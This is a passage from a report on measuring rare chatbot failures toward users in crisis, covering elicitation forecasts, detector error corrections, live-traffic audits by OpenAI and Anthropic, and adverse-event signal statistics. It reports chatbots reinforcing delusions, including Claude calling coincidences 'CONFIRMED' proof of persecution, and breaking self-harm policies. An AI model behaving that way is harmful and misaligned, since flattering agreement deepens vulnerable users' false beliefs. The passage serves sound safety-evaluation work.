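Next, Jones and colleagues rank the messages by score and keep the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 messages, the highest score marks the top 1/1,000 and the tenth highest marks the top 10/1,000. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest values from many distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern in which the logarithm of the share of messages above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten points.

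Finally, they extend the line to find the score *ψ* that only 1 in *n* messages should exceed in a deployment with *n* messages, then convert that score to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)). In the following invented example, the line passes through a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the tenth highest message and 1 in 1,000 at the highest.

| Messages | Score exceeded by one of them | Elicitation probability | Source |
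|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | Forecast |

No message in the test fails more than once in 1,000 tries, but the forecast is that a million messages will include one that fails about once in 18 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 messages. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 messages to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for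 a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The errors were this large partly because most of the tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller test that sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

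The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the difference in message volume between a laboratory test and a popular chatbot. They rest on ten messages, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line. And they assume that real users send the same kinds of messages as the test does, since Jones and colleagues studied only a change in the number of messages.

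Angell and colleagues later removed one of these weaknesses by using their importance sampling estimates, which count any harmful reply rather than one exact sentence. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good results. But the two parts often contained rewordings of the same request, so the test is stronger evidence that the method works for new wordings than for new subjects. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies forecasting outside language models and trains agents so that their worst cases are easier to predict.

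### Reaching rarer failures, and models with hidden workings

The importance sampling methods above require full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have for commercial chatbots. They also require examples of the failure to build a useful altered copy of the model. If nobody has yet seen the failure, finding those examples may be as hard as estimating its probability.

Yang and colleagues dealt with the second problem by training the altered copy towards the failure with a graded signal, so that it could improve before it had failed. A second signal held it back whenever the weights became unstable. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For the rarest group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used for training. But the models were very small, and the researchers chose events whose true probability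 they could work out, such as particular words appearing in a text. Even then, the estimates for the rarest events could be off by a factor of about 16 in the worse cases.

Weighted ensemble sampling runs the original model, not an altered copy. It shifts computation towards partial replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event, and tracks how much probability each one represents.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from outside. Their method divides one rare event into several common ones. The evaluator scores a batch of messages by how bad the replies are, keeps the worst tenth, and creates variations on those that do at least as badly. The worst tenth of the new batch then represents a hundredth of the original range of messages. Four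 such steps reach

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

and each step needs only enough messages to measure a probability of one in ten. As few as 200 evaluations were sometimes enough.

This approach needs a graded score, because a judge that only passes or fails replies can't identify the worst tenth of a batch of safe ones. SIM-VAIL's ten-point scales would suit it better than VERA-MH's three main ratings. In the two commercial models, Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long output, which a computer can count without a judge. Their messages also came from an artificial distribution of text, and they warn that the probabilities are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often something happens to real users.

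### Whether the methods suit conversations with people in crisis

No published study appears to apply importance sampling or extreme-value forecasts to simulated patients. Current tests report plain proportions, which is often enough. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) tested an assistant on 256 difficult simulated cases and found that it failed to escalate 33 patients with urgent safety needs, or 12.9%. With 33 failures, the relative error of that estimate is about 16%. Even the newest models in Transluce's evaluation reinforced delusions or mania often enough to measure by simple counting. Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts are worth the extra effort for the gravest failures, such as encouraging suicide, which newer models hardly ever showed in that evaluation.

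Those failures may develop over many turns, and each turn depends on the last. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), for instance, a model plays a distressed teenager for up to 20 exchanges, replying each time to the chatbot's last message. The researchers can study how the teenager's acceptance or refusal of help changes the conversation only if the chatbot offers help, which it does not always do. A rare early reply can lead to a conversation that the evaluator would otherwise never see.

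Angell and colleagues give a formula for this case but did not test it. A simulated user answers the altered model at each turn, and the evaluator multiplies together the weights of all the model's replies. The user's messages need no weights because the simulator would respond the same way to either model.

Small differences between the models accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of the weight varies independently for each piece of text, with a standard deviation of 0.05. By a standard approximation, 1,000 draws are then equivalent to 1,000 × exp(−0.0025*L*) equally weighted ones, where *L* is the number of pieces. That is about 600 for a single reply of 200 pieces, but about 7 for ten such replies. It is therefore much more practical to estimate the chance that the next reply fails, at a fixed point in a conversation, than the chance that a whole conversation goes wrong.

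Chatbot memory makes it harder to define a fixed input. An elicitation probability applies to everything the model receives, which in an app may include notes from months of earlier chats. Heavy users, such as those whose logs Moore and colleagues collected, each have a long history. A probability measured in a fresh conversation may be far too low for the same message from a heavy user, and even a million samples without the history would not correct that error. Evaluators could repeat the estimate with short, medium and long histories to measure how fast the probability rises.

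Extreme-value forecasts are especially sensitive to unrealistic test users because they depend on the ten riskiest inputs. With SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles, those ten would be a third of the test, too many to count as extreme. Generating thousands of messages from the 30 profiles would not solve this, since the top ten might all come from one simulated patient with one delusion. And if real users include a kind of person nobody has simulated, such as someone with a theory about faster-than-light travel, a line fitted to the other users' scores will not predict how the chatbot treats that person. Williams and colleagues raise a similar problem with replayed conversations, which contain no examples of how people will use features that do not exist yet.

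Judge errors may limit the accuracy of these estimates more than anything else. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the judge flags every failure but also 1 in 1,000 safe conversations. In a million conversations, it flags about 100 failures and 1,000 safe conversations, so the measured failure rate is about eleven times the true one. If the developer halves the true rate, the measured rate falls by less than 5%.

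Importance sampling does not remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target model's replies, whether or not the flags are correct. In the earlier example, a safe reply from the altered model had a weight of about 1.25. One false alarm among 1,000 such replies would add 0.00125 to the estimate, more than twelve times the true failure rate.

Wang and colleagues correct for an imperfect detector with the formula

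true rate = flagged rate × precision / sensitivity,

where precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures and sensitivity, as before, is the share of real failures caught. In the example, precision is 100/1,100, or 9%, which brings the measured 0.11% back to 0.01%. Precision depends on how common failures are, so the evaluator has to measure it on the same mix of conversations.

Clinicians could measure the judge's precision by rereading every conversation it flagged. At five minutes each, 1,100 conversations would take about 92 hours, which is feasible. Missed failures are much harder to rule out. If clinicians read 1,000 conversations that the judge passed and found nothing wrong, the rate of missed failures among passed conversations could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, 30 times the rate the evaluator is trying to measure. Testing the judge on severe replies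 that clinicians have already rated is a better check.

A first study could avoid several of these problems by using a model that anyone can download. The evaluator would stop simulated conversations just before a critical reply, write many versions of the user's last message, and estimate how likely the next reply is to fail. The evaluator could then check forecasts from half of the patient profiles against the other half, keeping each profile entirely in one half so that the same delusion did not appear in both. The developers of the most widely used chatbots would have to run the importance sampling themselves or give outside evaluators the access required to do it.

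## Measuring rare crises in live traffic

Tests before release estimate how a chatbot treats people in crisis. Measuring how many such people use it, and how often it fails them, requires live conversations, which the company running the chatbot holds. The company has to find perhaps several hundred people in every million users, using an automated detector that makes mistakes.

### How common crises are on ChatGPT

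In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

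ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people, as the technology newsletter Platformer calculated, and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

The first row suggests that people with signs of psychosis or mania show them in roughly one message in seven, if they write about as much as everyone else. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because the two columns use different definitions. The 0.15% leaves out users who only hint at suicide or mention suicidal thoughts without a plan, so the share of users with any sign of suicidal thinking is probably higher.

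Dividing figures from separate studies is even riskier. In one count, 10 messages in every 100,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced such beliefs in 5.2 replies per 100,000. These figures don't establish that the model fails half the time, because the count of bad replies may include odd beliefs that fall well short of an emergency, and different judges made the two counts in different periods.

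OpenAI does not appear to have updated these shares, although it publishes test scores with each new model. Google's *An update on our mental health work* announces $30 million for crisis hotlines, but Google does not appear to have released comparable figures for its Gemini chatbot. The nearest newer figure comes from Anthropic, which found severe vulnerability in roughly 1 in 300 Claude conversations during one week of December 2025. That category covers acute crises of every kind, including abuse and medical emergencies, so the figure does not show that psychosis or suicidality is more common among Claude's users.

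### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

OpenAI published the estimates with evidence that an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies. The evidence came from live traffic and from difficult test conversations, more than 1,000 each for mental health and for suicide. The table shows the test scores as failure rates, so 27% compliance with OpenAI's guidelines appears as 73%.

| | Test failures, August model | Test failures, October model | Fall in test | Estimated fall in traffic |
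|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 73% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled three quarters of users with psychosis in August. Choosing cases this way also favours the newer model, just as choosing conversations that had gone badly probably favoured the models that Moore and colleagues tested on them.

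The estimated 65% fall in poor replies in live traffic is closer to what users experience, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. Poor replies might have fallen from 20% to 7% of the relevant conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. Both are falls of 65%, but the first leaves twenty times as many poor replies. The estimate also depends on how well the detector finds the relevant conversations.

Tests and live traffic can give conflicting results. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% of the previous model's. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in an online experiment with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

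The simulated users were adversarial, so they may have found a weakness that real users rarely encounter. The online experiment may also have missed a modest increase. Suppose the old model gives unsafe help with self-harm in 4 of 100,000 replies, about the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling, OpenAI would need about 200,000 replies from each model, which ChatGPT produces very quickly. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 11 million from each. If the detector works, the online result is therefore good evidence against a tripling in real use, but weaker evidence that nothing got worse.

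### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example, 700 of a million users were in a psychotic or manic state, and the detector had a sensitivity of 90%. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else instead of 1%, its specificity, the share of those other users it does not flag, would be 99.9%.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
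| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Healthy users still make up 61% of the people it flags. A company that reported the flagged share as the prevalence would give a figure of 0.163%, more than twice the true one. Raising the threshold for a flag would remove some false alarms but miss more people in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

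Developers can easily overlook this problem because they test detectors on sets with many more problem cases than live traffic contains. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used such a set to compare OpenAI models as detectors of bad chatbot behaviour, and the more capable models did better. This is a sensible way to rank detectors, but the precision it measures (the share of flags that are correct) does not apply to live traffic. If half the users in a test set were in crisis, 99.9% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct, compared with 39% in live use.

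### Correcting the count

If a company knows its detector's error rates, it can work back from the flagged share to the true one. Let *P* be the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *A* the share of users flagged. The flagged users are the real cases that the detector catches plus the healthy users it flags by mistake:

*A* = *P* × *Se* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*).

Solving for *P* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

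*P* = (*A* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

In the example, that is (0.001629 − 0.001)/0.899, or 0.07%, as it should be.

The correction works only if the specificity is almost exactly right. Suppose the detector's real specificity is 99.85%, while the company still believes it is 99.9%. The detector now raises 1,499 false alarms and flags 2,129 people in all. The company calculates

(0.002129 − 0.001) / 0.899 ≈ 0.00126, or 0.126%,

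almost double the true prevalence. Now suppose instead that the company observes the original 1,629 flags and discovers that its specificity was 99.85% all along. Its corrected estimate drops from 0.07% to 0.014%. A mistake of one twentieth of a percentage point can therefore multiply or divide the answer. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were really 80% instead of 90%, the company would arrive at 0.062%.

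To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would need reviewers to confirm that about 384,000 users showed no signs. Even then, the estimated prevalence would be uncertain by about a sixth.

OpenAI does not give its detector's false-positive or false-negative rate with its estimates. A detector with a specificity of 99.93% would flag 0.07% of users even if none of them were ill. OpenAI may well have corrected for false alarms, and because it consulted many clinicians, it is unlikely that every flagged case was a false alarm. But outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's 0.07% estimate depends on the correction.

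Specificity can also change while the detector stays the same. If a popular series about suicide leads thousands of people to write their own endings, false alarms rise, and the company may wrongly conclude that more users are in crisis. Claude's suicide and self-harm detector deliberately flags fictional scenarios as well as possible suicidal thoughts because, according to Anthropic, it is meant to show users a banner with sources of help. This design is reasonable because a needless banner does little harm, but counting banners would be a poor way to estimate how many people are in crisis.

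### Reviewing what the detector passed

A company can avoid assuming a specificity by having people check the detector's work. In two-stage sampling, the cheap detector first sorts all users into flagged and unflagged. Clinicians then read the chats of a random sample from each group. If the groups contain *N*₁ and *N*₀ users, and clinicians find *x*₁ real cases among *n*₁ flagged users and *x*₀ among *n*₀ unflagged ones, then

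estimated total = *N*₁ × *x*₁/*n*₁ + *N*₀ × *x*₀/*n*₀.

If the clinicians read the chats of 500 flagged and 2,000 unflagged users from the example, they would find about 193 real cases among the flagged users. Each represents about 3.3 flagged users (1,629/500), which gives an estimate of 630 real cases among all flagged users, plus or minus about 60.

The detector missed 70 people among the 998,371 unflagged users. The clinicians have an 87% chance of finding none of them, in which case the estimated total stays at 630. If they find one, that person counts as 500 people and the estimate rises to about 1,130. Over many repetitions the estimates would average 700, the true total, but a single review is unlikely to come close to it. If the clinicians find nobody, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of about 1,500 missed people.

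Nearly all the uncertainty thus comes from unflagged users. For a fixed number of reviews, the most precise design would check about ten unflagged users for every flagged one. Safety teams instead review mostly flagged chats, because they expect to find people who need help there.

Clinicians can reduce their work by using the detector's scores to choose which unflagged users to review. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged users with the highest scores include 60 of the 70 missed cases. If clinicians reviewed a random 2,000 of these users, they would find about six cases, each representing only ten people. They would still have to sample the remaining 978,000, because the most worrying missed cases may have low scores. For example, someone in crisis might calmly ask who will take their dog, and the detector could score that question close to zero.

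The nearest published example reviewed only one of the two groups. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), several of whose authors work for Slingshot AI, the maker of the chatbot Ash, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Ash has a separate safety classifier that shows a crisis banner. A language model judge read every conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not flagged, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

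The psychologists found three cases of self-harm in which the user had received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. Those three cases are 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those the judge had flagged, which implies about 790 flagged conversations. The result is a lower bound, as Stamatis and colleagues say, because nobody read a sample of the other 19,200 or so. In the second half of the audit, a psychologist saw a conversation only if the judge had flagged it in three of its four readings, rather than one, so the later batch was less likely to reveal failures.

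The audit counted a conversation as safe if the user received crisis resources, whatever else Ash wrote. With that caveat, it supports the view that hard-case tests overstate how often chatbots fail in everyday use. On published sets of suicide and self-harm prompts, Ash gave unwanted answers up to 11% of the time. But the researchers ran those tests without the separate classifier that protects users in the real app, so the comparison is not quite fair.

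### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of such failures in live traffic, classified about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the conversation changed the user.

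A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. Reality distortion counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief, for instance by agreeing that the government was plotting against the user, or supplied fabricated information.

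Severe reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe distortion of moral judgement occurred in about 1 in 2,100, and severe distortion of action in about 1 in 6,000. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider conservative for a large chatbot, 0.076% would be 76,000. This rate is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, whether or not the user was ill.

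In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Some users asked whether they were crazy. Claude rarely invented claims outright. It mostly agreed with what the user already believed, the user built on the agreement, and the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues had produced the same pattern with simulated users. In about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, users appeared to have adopted the belief or acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship.

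The 1 in 1,300 rate could be too low or too high. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept, so the true rate could be around a tenth higher. False alarms could matter far more. If Opus wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for two thirds of the reported rate. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as high-precision estimates.

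The rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. Moderate or severe distortion of some kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up 40% of the total. A chatbot that gained many programmers as users would appear safer even if it treated everyone as before.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably. Few users rate their chats, and those who do may be unusual, so the effect may be larger or smaller among users as a whole. Even so, a company that relied on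 complaints or poor ratings to find reinforced delusions would miss many of them.

Sheahan's method for finding unknown problems has a similar weakness. It uses models to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method should help to find discouraged or frightened users, but it will help less in finding someone in a manic episode who is delighted with every reply.

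### What the logs leave out

Even a perfect detector would count only the crises that show in what users write. Clinicians measure sensitivity by comparing the detector with their own reading of the chat, so a sensitivity of 90% means that it catches 90% of the crises clinicians can see in the text. If a suicidal person only ever asks for recipes, the clinician and the detector will both miss the crisis, and two-stage sampling will too.

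Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. A user may mention despair on Monday and ask an apparently innocent question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in such cases. The same problem affects measurement. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation in isolation, so they could not see whether a user's belief hardened from one week to the next.

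People also disappear from the data. If a user stops writing, the company can't tell whether they recovered, moved to another chatbot, went into hospital or died. Suppose 1,000 people are in crisis one week and 300 of them leave after a cold refusal. The next week's count falls to 700, and the chatbot seems to be serving a healthier population. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures for users who acted on distorted beliefs as a minimum because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

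### The privacy cost of looking

OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. As a result, the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

Measuring crises in live traffic means that software, and sometimes a stranger, reads what people may have told nobody else. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material, and a worker who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. When OpenAI detects someone planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account. A person who fears this may stop confiding in the chatbot,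 which makes the crisis harder to count and respond to.

Two-stage sampling makes the conflict worse, because most of the chats clinicians would read come from people who are well. A company can justify reading flagged chats by saying it is trying to help someone, but it can't give unflagged users that reason for reading theirs.

Asking users for permission solves the ethical problem but can bias the sample. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had opted in, and Sheahan used conversations from people whose settings allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. People who believe they are under surveillance have a reason to decline, so a sample of willing users may contain too few people with the delusions an evaluator wants to count.

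Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which models classify conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, so researchers see patterns rather than individual chats. This protects users' privacy much better than human review. But the researchers found that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations, and nobody can reread the hidden chats to check a doubtful case. A reasonable compromise would be to have models classify all the traffic and clinicians read both flagged and unflagged chats, but only from users who agree. The company could then compare the models' scores for users who agreed and users who refused, to see how much the two groups differ.

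### Depending on the company's figures

Outsiders can rerun a published test, but they depend on the company to count its users in crisis, as Transluce did for its usage patterns. The company decides what counts as a sign of crisis and whether to publish the results. It also has a stake in them, since a high count raises the risk of lawsuits and a large drop in the count is good publicity.

Companies could avoid some of this dependence without releasing any chats. A company could publish the raw flagged share next to the corrected one, the detector's error rates with their margins of error, and the number of flagged and unflagged users whom clinicians reviewed. If it claims a fall of, say, 65%, it could also give the rates before and after. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools will change. It could address this by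 running the old and new detectors on the same week of traffic and reporting both results.

Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions so that other companies could apply them to their own users. The definition of a failure would then be the same, though differences between the companies' users would still affect the comparison. An outside auditor could also give a company a few thousand conversations that clinicians had labelled, withholding the labels. The company would run its detector on them, and the auditor would calculate the error rates. With a few thousand ordinary conversations, the auditor could catch a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them, but could not distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from 99.85%. That would take tens of thousands of conversations, which is still a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

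## Collecting and screening reports of harm, as drug safety does

A company that searches its users' chats for crises sees only what users write, and loses track of them when they stop writing. Drug safety also uses reports from people who notice that a patient has come to harm. Each report describes the harm and lists the medicines the patient was taking. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, still depends heavily on such reports.

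Drug safety relies on reports of harm after approval because trials before approval are too small to show rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Among a million patients, that would be 1,000 cases. Trials also often leave out people with several illnesses. Chatbot tests with a few dozen simulated users have both problems.

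### From one patient to the database

Suppose a woman takes lorlatinib for lung cancer and starts forgetting appointments. Her doctor suspects the drug and sends a report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She could also report it herself or tell the manufacturer. Nobody has to prove that the drug was responsible, because the reports cover adverse events, meaning any harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

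The report enters the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System with her age and sex, the drug and the dates she took it, what happened and how it ended. "Keeps forgetting appointments" is recorded as "memory impairment", a standard term in a medical dictionary called MedDRA, where it falls under the broader class of nervous system disorders. National agencies also send reports to the World Health Organization's international database, maintained by a centre in Uppsala, Sweden.

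Researchers then search the database for patterns. In *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer*, Wei, Lai and Zheng (2026) analysed 7,296 FDA reports on seven cancer drugs. When reports shared a case number, they kept only the latest version. Forty of the remaining reports linked lorlatinib to memory impairment. To judge whether 40 was high, they had to compare it with reports about other drugs.

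### Four statistics from one table

The same comparison works for chatbots. In this invented database, each report names one chatbot.

| | Delusion | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 100 | *d* = 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 130 | 10,870 | *N* = 11,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of chatbot A's reports that concern delusions by the same share for the others:

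PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 3% / 1% = 3.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, so it compares 30 to 970 with 100 to 9,900:

ROR = *ad*/*bc* = (30 × 9,900)/(970 × 100) ≈ 3.06.

The two are close because delusions are a small part of all reports. The odds ratio has a simple 95% interval, which comes from the standard error of its logarithm:

√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*) ≈ 0.21.

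Multiplying and dividing 3.06 by exp(1.96 × 0.21), or about 1.5, gives an interval from 2.0 to 4.6. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 reports in the first cell.

The information component (IC) compares the observed count with the count to expect if chatbot and event were unrelated. Delusions make up 130 of all 11,000 reports, so among chatbot A's 1,000 reports the expected number is

*E* = 1,000 × 130/11,000 ≈ 11.8.

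The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count, log₂(30/11.8), or about 1.3. It is zero when the two counts match and rises by one each time the ratio doubles. Analysts usually add a half to both counts, which barely changes the result here but makes it more stable when counts are small.

Small counts need more caution. A little-used chatbot B might have 100 reports in the same database, three of them about mania. If the whole database contains 33 reports of mania, chatbot B's expected count is 0.3, and its observed count is ten times that. But one duplicate or one family with a grievance could account for much of the excess.

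The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) deals with this by pulling ratios from small counts towards a typical value. It first estimates from the whole database how much the ratio of observed to expected varies across all pairs of product and event. It then treats that spread as a starting assumption about each pair. In a simplified version, the starting assumption is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with parameters *α* and *β*. The adjusted ratio is then roughly

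EBGM ≈ (observed + *α* − ½) / (expected + *β*).

With *α* and *β* both set to 2, chatbot A's ratio falls only from 2.5 to 2.3, while chatbot B's falls from 10 to 2.0. The full method uses a mixture of two gamma distributions and estimates their parameters from the database.

Wei and colleagues used all four statistics with common thresholds. The table applies these to the two invented chatbots. Chi-squared measures how far the four cells differ from what chance would produce.

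| Measure | Usual threshold | Chatbot A, delusions | Chatbot B, mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared at least 4 | 3.0, chi-squared 31 | 10.9, chi-squared 25 |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | 3.06, lower limit 2.0 | 11.2, lower limit 3.4 |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 1.3, lower limit 0.7 | 2.1, lower limit 0.1 |
| EBGM | Lower 5% limit above 2 | 2.3, lower limit 1.7 | 2.0, lower limit 0.9 |

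Both chatbots pass the first three tests and fail the last. An analyst who wants early warning would follow up on both, while one with few staff might wait for more reports. Either choice is acceptable, but analysts should set the thresholds before looking at the data so that they can't pick whichever statistic gives the answer they prefer.

A pair that passes becomes a signal, a pattern in reports that justifies a proper study but does not prove that the drug caused the reaction. False signals are common because so many pairs are tested. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, give the example of a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions, where testing every pair takes 225 million such tables. If chance alone produced a signal in one table in 10,000, there would be 22,500 false signals. Reviewers therefore set aside pairs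 that are already known, very rare or medically implausible, sometimes discarding a real signal.

### Why a high ratio is not a rate

None of the four statistics uses the number of people who take the drug or use the chatbot, because the database covers only people who reported something. Suppose chatbot A has 100 million users and all other chatbots together have 10 million. Chatbot A then has 0.3 delusion reports per million users, and the others have 10 per million. Chatbot A's reporting ratio is still 3.0, although its users report delusions far less often.

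Most adverse events also go unreported, and nobody knows how many. If one in 100 harmed users files a report, chatbot A's 30 reports represent 3,000 harmed people. The ratio is still reliable only if the share of unreported cases is similar across products and events. If people harmed by chatbot A are three times as likely to report delusions as people harmed by other chatbots, that alone could produce the ratio of 3.0.

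Publicity can easily create such a difference. Suling and Pigeot warn that extensive media coverage of a suspected reaction can prompt reports that a medical expert's suspicion alone would not have. If a documentary about chatbot A leads 30 more people to report delusions, including some that occurred years ago, the chatbot's ratio rises from 3.0 to 5.8 without any new illness.

Unrelated complaints can have the opposite effect. Suppose a billing error brings in 2,000 extra reports about chatbot A. Delusions then account for 30 of its 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio drops to 1.0. The signal disappears even though the number of people reporting delusions hasn't changed. A database for chatbots should therefore keep complaints about bills, wrong answers and lost chats separate from reports of harm.

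Duplicates are also a problem because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event. Case numbers help only if someone has noticed that the reports describe the same event. Chatbot users often have accounts under invented names that their relatives may not know, so matching reports would probably be harder than in medicine.

### The cases in the news

There is no established public database of chatbot harms, so researchers have used news articles instead. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for English and French articles that linked a specific psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They screened the first 100 results for each query and found 71 eligible articles about 36 cases. Two people coded each article. The researchers did not check the reported facts against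 medical or court records.

The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, but all those it found date from September 2025 to January 2026. That may reflect a real increase in coverage, Google's tendency to return recent news, or both. Either way, the 36 cases are not a history of reported harm since ChatGPT's release.

Most of the review's figures count articles rather than people, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital stay. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults under 65. The numbers reflect which stories editors ran, and someone who recovers after two weeks of delusion is less likely to make the news.

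The evidence in the articles was weak by medical standards. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61, family testimony in eight, and a police or medical report in one. More than half of the 71 articles did not establish whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four mentioned another possible explanation. Even so, the wording was fairly careful, since 33 articles used "alleged" and only five used "caused".

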